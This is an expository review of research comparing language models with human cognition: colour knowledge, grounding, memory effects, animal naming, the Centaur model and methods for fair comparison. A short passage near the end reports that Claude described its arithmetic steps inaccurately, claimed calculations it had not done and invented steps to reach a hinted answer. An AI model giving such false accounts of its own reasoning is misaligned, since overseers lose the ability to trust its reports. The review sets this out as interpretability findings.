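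The researchers used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision, who compared pairs drawn from 93 colours. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from their hex codes. For comparison, the researchers calculated the difference between the colours in each pair from their RGB values (the amounts of red, green and blue light) and from their CIELAB coordinates.

| Compared with people | Correlation | Colours matched without names |
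|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Guessing would match about 1% of the colours. A hex code lists a colour's amounts of red, green and blue, so GPT-4 could in principle have calculated its answers from the codes. The RGB result makes a simple calculation of this kind unlikely. The low match for CIELAB also suggests that Abdou and colleagues were comparing their models with only a rough approximation of human colour perception.

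### Ratings of sight, touch and movement

Grounding is the connection of a concept to perception or action, beyond its links to other words. If grounding matters for learning what words mean, models should be worst at judging the aspects of meaning that depend most on the senses and the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the instructions that people had followed when rating 4,442 words.

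Each word had 18 kinds of rating. Seven were for qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or how easy to imagine something is. Six were for how much people experience something through each sense, including sensations inside the body, and five were for how much they experience it by moving parts of the body, such as the legs. The median correlation with people's average ratings was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4 on the first seven, and 0.35 and 0.57 on the other eleven.

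In the published version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), the researchers added two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. They also checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table counts the cases in which they found no evidence that it did:

| Type of rating | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini together |
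|---|---|---|
| Not specific to sense or movement | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The size of the gap for the senses depends on the method. When Xu and colleagues compared similarity structures instead of single ratings, the two OpenAI models did almost as well on the senses as on the first group of ratings, but still much worse on movement. The Google models did much worse on both.

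It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from a lack of sensory experience. GPT-3.5's ratings of how much people experience things by sight correlated only 0.27 with people's ratings. Yet blind people's average rating on a similar question was close to sighted people's. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes evidence that fine-tuning a model on some of the human ratings substantially improves its ratings of other words. Before fine-tuning, the model may have had much of the relevant information but been unable to express it as a number from 0 to 5.

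### Listing what comes to mind

A rating task specifies which aspect of a word the model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested which aspects models mention when the task doesn't specify one. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and associations with other words.

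Compared with people, the models listed more word associations and fewer emotions and internal states. The researchers then tested whether models and people used each category for the same nouns. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38, compared with an estimate of about 0.97 between two groups of people. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

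The human answers in this experiment came from a German study, so translation could explain some of the difference. But a second experiment, based on a different human study, gave almost the same result: the best model scored 0.37, compared with 0.92 for people. Part of the gap seems to come from the later training that turns a model into an assistant, since models without it were moderately closer to people.

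When the researchers asked the same 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how much each noun relates to colour or emotion, the best correlation rose to 0.76, compared with about 0.87 for people. They also found features in two of Google's Gemma 3 models that followed people's ratings, mostly with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. These last correlations may be somewhat too high because they are for the best match on each scale. Turning up the feature for social meaning raised the share of social properties in the model's lists by 14.7 percentage points, which suggests the feature can influence what the model writes.

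So the models have much of this information but, when they answer freely, don't use it as people do. Some blind people similarly name the colours of fruit accurately but don't use colour to sort fruit. The abstract nouns in this experiment have no typical colour, though, so the result may not apply to things that have one, such as bananas.

### What training on images changes

In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was especially large for sight, where its ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5. Across the 18 ratings, GPT-4 tended to improve more on GPT-3.5 when the rating was more closely related to sight. The researchers attribute this to training on images. However, GPT-4 was more capable in many other ways, and Gemini, which was also trained on images, on every sensory rating agreed with people less well than people agreed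 with one another.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, made a fairer comparison by testing models against versions of the same models that had been further trained on images. The models answered 1,400 multiple-choice questions in text, such as how the hue of burgundy differs from that of red. In four such pairs, the models with image training scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average. By contrast, the larger of two text-only Qwen2 models scored 13 points higher than the smaller one. The best model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, compared with 86% for people.

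Showing a model the colours instead of giving it hex codes also made little difference. In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, GPT-4's average correlation with the students was 0.76 when it was shown coloured squares, not significantly different from its best result with codes. In Kawakita and colleagues' study, the version shown the colours matched slightly fewer of them to people's than the version given the codes.

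These tests measure whether images improve a model's general knowledge of colour. Images also give a model information about the colour of a particular object, which may differ from the colour it has learned to associate with that kind of object.

### When a strawberry is blue

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, edited pictures of 575 objects to give them the wrong colour, then asked three models two kinds of question about them. If the picture showed a blue strawberry, for example, the correct answer to "What color is this strawberry?" was blue, and the models answered this kind of question correctly 82–84% of the time. The correct answer to "What color are most strawberries?" was still red, but the models answered this kind correctly only 38–47% of the time, compared with 84–87% when the picture showed the normal colour.

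The models still contained information about the usual colour. When the researchers read one model's most likely answer at each layer, the usual colour often became more likely in the middle and later layers, before the colour in the picture overtook it near the end.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for the parts of a model that let it give an object's usual colour when a picture shows a different one. In five models with 3 to 10 billion weights, accuracy on questions such as "What color is a strawberry usually?" fell from 92–96% with normal pictures to 18–56% with altered ones. For cases in which a model had correctly answered questions about both the usual colour and the colour in the picture, the researchers switched off a small group of attention heads, between 2.5% and 4.8% of the total. This changed 68–96% of the answers about the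 usual colour to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the picture.

They concluded that the models answer from the picture by default and need these heads to answer from what they have learned. They also found that information from the picture takes effect in earlier layers than the learned colour, which seems to contradict the earlier study. But they examined only correct answers, while the earlier study also included cases in which the model's answer followed the picture instead of what it had learned. The methods also differed. One reads off the model's likely answer at each layer, and the other tests which activations can change that answer.

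In other tests, learned knowledge overrides the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models often failed to notice a fourth stripe added to the three-stripe Adidas logo. Across seven kinds of image, the models counted correctly only 17% of the time. *CounterCount* (2026) studies the same problem with parts of objects, such as ears and wheels. Colours can also cause this kind of mistake. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most models were only about 30% accurate when objects had unexpected colours.

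The background may explain some of the disagreement about colours, because a familiar scene may bias a model towards an object's usual appearance. Vo and colleagues found that removing the background raised accuracy on their counting test by 21 percentage points, and Golovanevsky and colleagues used pictures with plain white backgrounds. In any case, a model that gives the wrong colour in these tests may still have information about the right one, but have relied on the wrong source for the question.

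### Knowledge of colour or of what people say about it

The matching ratings may mean that text is enough to learn the content of colour knowledge, including which colours objects have and how colours relate to each other. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* supports this view, concluding that language alone can convey a surprising amount of information about perception. What people born blind know about colour also supports it.

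Much of the evidence from models is less direct, because it comes from GPT-4. Mukherjee and colleagues treat the version that received hex codes as a language-only model, but Xu and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4 learned from images as well as text. If it did, its close match to human colour judgements doesn't show that text alone is enough to produce them. GPT-3.5, which learned only from text, captured the broad relations between colours but usually failed to match individual shades. In Yang and colleagues' paired models, training on images helped only a little, which suggests that images were not the main reason GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. However, those models were much weaker than GPT-4 and answered different questions.

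A more sceptical interpretation is that a model with human-like ratings has only learned what people say about colour. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* reports that GPT-4 divides the same hex codes into different colour categories in Russian and in English, so its answers depend on the language as well as the colours. Russian and English speakers also divide colours differently, so this is not strong evidence that the model differs from people. The models' training data may also have included published human ratings.

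Few people have written about how 93 particular shades compare with one another, or which of 71 shades best suits "justice". Unless GPT-4 had memorised the published ratings, it must have worked out many of its answers from other information. The sceptical view is therefore hard to defend if it means that models only repeat statements they have read.

The claim may instead be that models learn about colour indirectly, from descriptions by people who can see. This is compatible with the first interpretation, because a model could learn the content of colour knowledge by learning what people say. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) note in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that if language already contains rich sensory information, knowledge gained from language is difficult to separate from knowledge gained through the senses.

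*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests a practical test of whether grounding matters. If there are no measurable differences in how models with and without grounding represent a concept, there is little reason to claim that grounding matters for the question being studied. By that standard, grounding seems to matter little for knowing that bananas are yellow or that orange is close to red. It matters much more for tasks that require perception. A text-only model may know that ripe bananas are yellow and unripe ones are green, but it can't tell from a photograph whether a banana is ripe.

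## Whether models show human patterns of recall and error

A model can have much the same information about colours as a person and still retrieve it differently. Psychologists can't observe retrieval directly, so they study its effects on behaviour, such as delays, mistakes and the order in which things come to mind. Delays helped them work out how people check that a robin is a bird. Researchers have looked for several of these effects in language models.

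### Three signs of how people retrieve

In experiments that the psychologist John Anderson began in the 1970s, people learn sentences such as "The lawyer is in the park" and later judge whether a given sentence was on the list. The more places they have learned for the lawyer, the longer they take to recognise any one of those sentences. This is the fan effect, and a concept's fan is the number of facts attached to it. In Anderson's theory of memory, ACT-R, each memory has a level of activation:

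A = B + Σ W(j) · (S − ln fan(j)), summed over the cues j

Here the cues are "lawyer" and "park", B is the memory's activation without any cues, W(j) is the weight of each cue, and S is the greatest strength a link can have. Suppose B is 0, S is 2 and each cue has a weight of 0.5. If the lawyer and the park each appear in one sentence, the activation is 2. If each appears in four sentences, the activation falls to 2 − ln 4, or about 0.6, so the sentence takes longer to retrieve.

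People also remember things that never happened. After studying a list that includes "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", they often say that "sleep" was on it. The usual explanation is that the related words activate the idea of sleep, which people then mistake for a memory of the word.

When people name as many animals as they can in a few minutes, they tend to produce clusters, such as several pets followed by several big cats. Some psychologists compare this to foraging, in which an animal leaves a bush once the berries become scarce. But a random walk between associated animals can produce similar clusters, so even in people the clusters alone don't show which process produced them.

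### Recognising facts in a prompt

In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) mainly tested GPT-4.1. They put a list of 32 sentences about people and places in its prompt, then asked about each sentence and 32 new combinations of the same people and places. Accuracy was 99.1% when each person and place appeared in one sentence, and 91.5% when each appeared in two.

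In a larger test, they used made-up names for objects and locations, with fans from 1 to 20. The table compares the results with two earlier experiments on people:

| | Change in fan | Studied facts accepted | New combinations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Wickelgren and Corbett, 1977) | 1 to 2 | 98% to 90% | 3% to 7% |
| People (Reder and Ross, 1983) | 1 to 4 | No consistent decline | 9% to 22% |
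| GPT-4.1 | 1 to 20 | 97.0% to 98.8% | 16.9% to 52.5% |

GPT-4.1 almost never missed a fact from the list, but it accepted more combinations that weren't there as the fan (the number of facts that share a person or place) increased. ACT-R instead predicts that evidence for the real facts should weaken. The result better fits global-matching models, a rival theory of human memory in which a sentence seems familiar if it resembles many things on the list. When the lawyer and the park each appear in 20 sentences, "The lawyer is in the park" will seem familiar even if the two never appeared together. An attention head that attended to earlier mentions of either word could have a similar effect.

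In people, the fan effect is mainly a delay. In a 2012 experiment by Schneider and Anderson, people with enough time were as accurate on higher-fan facts as on lower-fan ones. A transformer processes each token with the same number of layers, so it can't take longer over a difficult "yes" or "no". The comparison with people therefore covers only mistakes, not response times.

The evidence for false memories is weaker. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 eight lists of 15 related words. It recognised every word it had studied, and accepted 11.4% of the unlisted words that the lists were designed to suggest, compared with 5.3% of other new words. The researchers call this highly consistent with the human effect, but people accept such words more often than GPT-4.1 did. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, accepted none.

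Some of the other comparisons are hard to interpret. Cao and colleagues count GPT-4.1's lower accuracy on longer lists as human-like, but they also cite evidence that list length has little or no effect on people's recognition in well-controlled experiments. As in people, repeating one fact did not make the model worse at recognising the rest. GPT-4.1 recognised words equally well in every position, whereas people recall the first and last words of a list best. But position matters less when people only have to recognise words, and the model's perfect score would hide any effect of position.

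In all these tests, the list was still in the prompt when the model answered, so the model was like a person answering with the list in front of them. The results are therefore evidence about how a model uses its prompt, not about how its weights store what it learned in training. To test what the weights store, researchers could train a model on one fact about each of some invented people and 20 about each of others, then ask about them without including the facts in the prompt.

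### Making models forget

Models remember the contents of a prompt far better than people remember what they have just read. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tasks, such as retelling a story and describing routes on a map from memory. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits in order, while every model could repeat 20.

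To measure how human-like a model's scores were, the researchers calculated

similarity = 1 − W

where W is the average amount by which the model's scores would have to change to have the same distribution as people's, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. If two people scored 0.3 and 0.5 and a model scored 1 both times, W would be 0.6 and the similarity 0.4.

Telling the models to act like human participants did not change their similarity to people on the digit task. Reminding them that people have limited memories helped only a few. Next, the researchers had each model take notes in a store with four entries, roughly the number of items that people can hold in mind, and answer from the notes alone. This raised the similarity of the small model Qwen3-8B by 0.61 on the digit task. On questions about a Wikipedia passage, it made no difference to the similarity of Claude Opus 4.6, perhaps because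 four entries can hold a good summary.

The models' mistakes did not become more human-like even when their scores did. When people got a sequence wrong, they still gave the right number of digits 55% of the time. Models that had been reminded of human limits gave the right number in 87% of their wrong answers, often changing just one or two digits in the middle. Models with the four-entry store tended to leave off the end of the sequence. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for the models with the reminder and 94% for those with the store.

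GPT-5.4 also became more human-like when the prompt included other people's results on the same task, but results from a different memory task barely helped. It seems to have imitated the examples rather than inferred how a person with limited memory would perform.

### Naming animals

Naming animals is a better test of stored knowledge, because the prompt doesn't contain the answers. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026) compared lists of animals from 82 people with lists from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People had three minutes. The models had no time limit, but the researchers matched the lengths of the models' lists to those of people's lists.

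The researchers used another model to turn the animals into vectors, then measured the distance between two vectors x and y as

distance = 1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. They calculated three things for each list: how far each new animal moved the list's overall meaning, how unpredictably large and small moves followed each other, and how widely the animals were spread around the list's average. People scored higher than all three models on every measure. The researchers suggest that the models rely more on clusters and switch between them less, although they did not count clusters or switches directly.

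Part of the difference may come from the instructions. The researchers told the models to play people in 30 occupations to get more varied lists, and a model playing a farmer might name only farm animals. The result also depends on the measure, since earlier studies built networks from such lists and found that models' associations were more dispersed than people's.

The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. They conclude that no setting matched people on all three measures, but they also report that Gemini at a temperature of 0.6 was close to people on each one. The safer conclusion is that a model can match people on one measure without matching them on the others. GPT-4o, for instance, took steps similar in size to people's at several temperatures but always kept to a narrower range of animals.

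### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Researchers can also train a model to reproduce human patterns instead of looking for them in ordinary models. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a Llama model with 70 billion weights that was fine-tuned on written records of 160 psychological experiments. In those experiments, about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices.

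They tested it on people whose records it had not seen. For each of a person's N choices, the model gave a probability p to the option the person went on to choose, and its score was

score = −(1/N) Σ ln p

A lower score is better. Raising e to the power of minus the score gives a typical value of p:

| Model | Average score | Typical probability of the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
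| Psychologists' models of particular tasks | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama before fine-tuning | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments compared. It also predicted choices well when a game's story was changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and in tests of logical reasoning, which its training had left out. Like people in an earlier study of economic games, Centaur was worse at predicting an artificial player's moves (35% correct) than a human player's (64%).

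Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was exploiting statistical cues. They chose four tasks on which it had done especially well and removed the instructions, leaving the record of what happened in each round. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks, and on two of them it did so even when only the sequence of choices was left. In another test, they replaced the instructions with an order always to choose the letter J, and Centaur continued to predict the human choices.

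Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions. The test with the letter J is weak evidence for this. In the record that followed, the participant often chose other letters, so a system trained to predict that participant should learn to ignore the instruction to choose J. Centaur also did best with the original instructions, so it must use them to some extent. The test with only the choices is stronger evidence, because people's choices follow patterns, such as repeating the last one, and a model can predict many choices from these patterns without representing the task.

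Other critics tested whether Centaur has human limits. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ greatly from people's. Their paper, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, adds that even a model without these faults might teach psychologists little, because predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

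When The New York Times (2025) put similar objections to Marcel Binz, he agreed that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but hoped that it could serve as a benchmark for new theories. In an example from the original paper, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers started with a simple rule that chose the product with more positive ratings and used the best expert to break ties. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not, in which people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a better expert. A revised rule that weighed both considerations predicted the choices about as well as Centaur did.

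This is a good answer to the charge that Centaur is useless to psychologists, but it is no evidence that Centaur works through the same process as people. The explanation came from the revised rule, which people can understand, and Centaur only showed where the first rule had failed. Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than the original Llama's. As with a probe, this shows that the activations contain related information, but not that Centaur and the brain use it in the same way.

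### What a shared mistake can show

A shared mistake is usually more informative than a shared correct answer. Two systems may both say that bananas are yellow because bananas are yellow, but the facts can't explain why both make the same unusual error. Mistakes can also rule out some processes. GPT-4.1 accepted new combinations of familiar words, which it would not have done if it had searched its prompt for an exact match to each sentence.

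Language models can reproduce human patterns of recall and error without searching memory as people do, because they learn from text that contains the results of human retrieval. People often write "cat" near "dog" and "tired" near "sleep", so a model can learn to list animals in clusters or to associate "sleep" with a list of related words. Psychologists have also published the word lists that Cao and colleagues used, along with the mistakes people make on them, and GPT-4.1 may have been trained on both. Centaur was deliberately trained to copy human responses.

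Training a model to be an assistant can remove some of what it has picked up from people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on records from about 208,000 participants. Models generally predicted people's responses better before this training than after it, and the gap was larger in newer generations of Qwen models. The studies of memory and animal naming used assistants, so they may understate how human-like a model is when it has learned only to predict text.

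Copying is a less convincing explanation for GPT-4.1's mistakes with made-up names, because no one had written about those objects and locations before. The interference probably comes from how the model uses its prompt, and may resemble the process that global-matching models describe in people. If researchers could find attention heads that respond to familiar words whether or not the words had appeared together, they could switch those heads off and see whether the model stopped accepting the new combinations.

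## How to compare a model with a person fairly

GPT-4.1 took its memory tests with the list of facts still in its prompt, while people in the matching experiments had to rely on memory. Unequal conditions like these can create a difference between a model and a person, or hide one. Psychologists have the same problem when they compare infants with adults, or people with other animals, and some of their solutions also work for language models.

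### Knowing something and showing it

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of infants, who drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed infants objects resting on a surface or floating in mid-air, the infants looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

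Machines can also seem less like people than they are when their answers are restricted. One image-recognition program labelled a pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". A person would probably describe the bars and swirls, but the program had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from labels on the same list, their choices matched those of similar programs more often than chance. The limited options therefore explained part of the difference.

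A fair test can also confirm a difference. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that could barely judge whether two shapes were the same. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network still performed close to chance after a million. The only possible answers were "same" and "different", so a lack of suitable labels can't explain the failure. These networks are much older and simpler than current models, but the reasoning still applies.

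The linguist Roni Katzir argues that a language model's mistakes reflect its competence. A person who stumbles over a long sentence can recover with more time, he says, but extra time does not help a model. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe evidence against this. Models that get a problem wrong when they have to answer at once often solve it after writing out intermediate steps.

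One definition of competence is the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. Researchers who use it should decide in advance what help to allow, because any model could name the colour of a banana if the prompt contained the answer.

### Tasks that hide knowledge

A task demand is a difficulty unrelated to the ability a test is meant to measure. In an arithmetic test, a long story around the sum adds a task demand, whereas larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. In one comparison, the models either wrote an answer or chose between answers the researchers supplied. In one of the problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is a tempting answer.

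Models generally did better when the task demanded less, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. This relationship with size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities tested, but not for problems like the one about the coat. In one model, abilities also appeared earlier in training on the less demanding tests. A small model might therefore prefer "yellow" to "red" when given both, but fail to name the colour without being given options, even if it uses the same record for both questions.

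Asking a model for a judgement adds another demand. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Researchers can read these probabilities directly, or they can quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods in six models from Google and OpenAI. Direct measurement nearly always gave better results. The models' answers matched their own probabilities less closely as the questions became less like ordinary text to continue.

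Those models are old, and the researchers gave them no worked examples, so the gap may be smaller today. But a wrong answer to "Is a banana yellow?" is still weak evidence that a model lacks the information. Researchers should also compare the probabilities of "yellow" and "red" after "Bananas are". Those probabilities are imperfect evidence too, because people write about green bananas more often than yellow ones. Researchers can't make this comparison with many commercial models. OpenAI withdrew access to some of the necessary probabilities two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

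### Questions that a model has seen before

A model may also do well for the wrong reason. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023) lists 14 recommendations for giving cognitive tests to models and illustrates them with the Winograd Schema Challenge. One question in this test describes a trophy that won't go into a suitcase "because it's too small" and asks which is too small. Changing "small" to "large" changes the answer from the suitcase to the trophy. The test's designers thought answering would require knowledge of the world.

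By 2020, models were getting over 90% of the questions right. But some questions could be answered by word association alone. In a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it was going so fast", the association between "racecar" and "fast" is enough to tell what "it" refers to. Other researchers then removed the first half of each sentence, leaving only words such as "because it's too large". Models still chose the right answer more often than chance, although the remaining words didn't contain enough information to work it out. The original questions are also online, so newer models have probably been trained on them.

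Ivanova therefore recommends using new questions and adding control conditions that remove the information a model is supposed to use. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment with such a control. Models diagnosed neurological conditions from scans and written descriptions, and all but one did about as well without the scans, so they seem to have relied mainly on the descriptions.

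A model has to learn facts from somewhere, so a test of stored facts is still fair if the model has read that bananas are yellow. The test is spoiled if the model has read the test question with its answer, because it may have learned an answer it can use only for that question. Researchers can reduce this risk by writing new questions about known facts or by training a model on invented facts.

### Instructions and human baselines

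Lakretz and colleagues tested early language models on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". The models did worse than chance at choosing the right form of the inner verb, "holds", while people generally did better. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When he put two examples in the prompt, a model with 7 billion weights did at least as well as people, and a model with 70 billion did better than people on almost every type of sentence. Both models were larger than those in the original study, so the examples may not explain the whole improvement.

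Ivanova recommends testing people and models under the same conditions by default. If people need instructions, the model should get them too. If people can do a task without practice, researchers should call a model's performance human-level only if the model can also do it without practice.

Researchers also need to find out how people actually answer the questions. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people questions from nine AI tests, mostly about social situations, morality and humour. On average, people's answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time. One test labelled the statement "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness at an average of 69 out of 100.

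The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" to mean judging other minds against an exaggerated idea of human ability. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), this can happen when researchers excuse people's mistakes as slips but expect near-perfect accuracy from models. A more realistic standard is the performance of the students who misjudged 43% of Holyoak and Glass's harder false statements.

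People would disagree less about the colour of a banana than about humour, but their answers would still vary for objects such as potatoes or bricks. A test of colour knowledge should therefore ask people the same questions as the model and compare the model's answers with the range of theirs. It should also measure accuracy separately from similarity to people, since a model can match people's scores while making quite different mistakes.

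### Two opposite biases

Researchers can misjudge a model by assuming that it works as people do. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that researchers increasingly describe language models in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng think these terms are often useful, but question some of the assumptions behind them, such as the idea that models must reason in natural language. Kamath and colleagues began with a similar assumption about how Claude checks the colour of a banana, and Claude's correct answers alone would have given them no reason to doubt that assumption.

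The opposite mistake is to deny that a model has an ability because it fails or succeeds in an unfamiliar way. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of this bias. The first is to treat every failure as evidence that the model lacks the ability. In one experiment, a small network had learned a general method for a type of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier still interfered. Its scores on new sums improved when further training removed the memorised answers.

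The second form, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a successful method because it differs from the human one. They argue that the important question is how generally the method works. A system that stores a list of sums can't add numbers that are missing from the list, but a system with a general method can, even if no person would add that way.

This is a good argument about whether a model is competent, but the mechanism can still matter to whether the model resembles a person. Lappin describes a model, Qwen2.5-7B, that predicted people's judgements of how natural sentences sounded but responded differently to context. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with people's. In earlier experiments, reading a passage before a sentence had pulled people's ratings towards the middle of the scale. Looking at a picture first had little or no such effect on people, but it did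 affect Qwen's ratings.

Lappin also concludes that models rely mainly on pattern recognition rather than general reasoning. The evidence for this is weaker, because much of it comes from models far less capable than current ones, such as BERT, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and one of the main studies had no human comparison group.

### Why a model's explanation is not enough

Asking a model how it reached an answer is not a reliable substitute for this work, because its explanation can be wrong. When Claude added 36 and 59, for example, it said it had carried the one, but it had used two parallel paths. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing sums internally. If so, Claude learned to explain and to calculate from different parts of its training, and there is no reason to expect its explanations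 to match its calculations.

People make similar mistakes. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had any influence. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices with plausible theories about why someone would choose that way, rather than by observing their own mental processes.

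A model's explanation of how it reached an answer is sometimes accurate. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to that answer. So an explanation can suggest what to look for, but researchers have to check it against other evidence.

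### What a dissociation can prove

Psychologists often look for separate stores of knowledge by studying which abilities people lose together. The patient K.R. could recognise an animal's correct colour but not describe it, which is a single dissociation. The simplest alternative explanation is that one task is harder. Suppose a person's record of a colour has a strength of 5, and they need a strength of 4 to name the colour but only 2 to recognise it. Damage that reduces the strength to 3 will prevent naming and spare recognition, although both tasks use the same record.

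A double dissociation requires a second case with the opposite pattern, such as a patient who can name colours but not recognise them. A difference in difficulty can't explain both cases, because no amount of damage to a single record would prevent the easier task and spare the harder one. But a double dissociation doesn't prove there are two records, because one record could have two routes leading from it, with a different route damaged in each patient. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut produced a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words by damaging different parts of one artificial network, although neither part was devoted to one kind of word.

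Researchers can tell a damaged route from a damaged record by testing other facts. If a model can no longer name the colour of anything but can still check whether a given colour is right, it has probably lost a route. If it can't name the colour of a banana but can name the colour of a lemon, the damage is specific to bananas, though it could be in a link from a shared banana record to naming rather than in a separate record. The two differ little, because both hold information about bananas that serves only one kind of question.

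### A test with the colours of objects

Comparing mistakes is easier than causing damage. Suppose researchers choose 600 objects, each with one usual colour, and ask a model to name the colour of each. They also check each object with two yes-or-no questions, one giving the right colour and one a wrong colour. The model passes the check only if it answers both correctly. Otherwise, a model that always answered "yes" would pass every check.

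Suppose the model names 90% of the colours correctly and passes 90% of the checks. If success on one task had nothing to do with success on the other, they would still agree on many objects, because the model would usually get both right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the formula for this expected agreement, where p and q are the two accuracies:

expected = p · q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

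If the two tasks actually agree on 95% of objects, a measure called Cohen's kappa shows how far this exceeds chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.72

A kappa of 0 means that the agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means that the model succeeds and fails on exactly the same objects in both tasks. In numbers of objects, the results are:

| Result for an object | Expected by chance | Observed |
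|---|---|---|
| Both tasks right | 486 | 525 |
| Only naming right | 54 | 15 |
| Only checking right | 54 | 15 |
| Both tasks wrong | 6 | 45 |

Shared records for naming and checking would explain why the model fails both tasks for 45 objects instead of 6, but two separate sets of records could produce exactly the same table. Suppose 520 of the objects are so familiar that the model has learned their colours separately for each task. The other 80 are obscure, and it has learned their colours for neither. If it guesses on these and is right a quarter of the time on each task, it will get both tasks right for 5 objects, both wrong for 45, and only one right for 30. Adding the 520 familiar objects gives the observed results.

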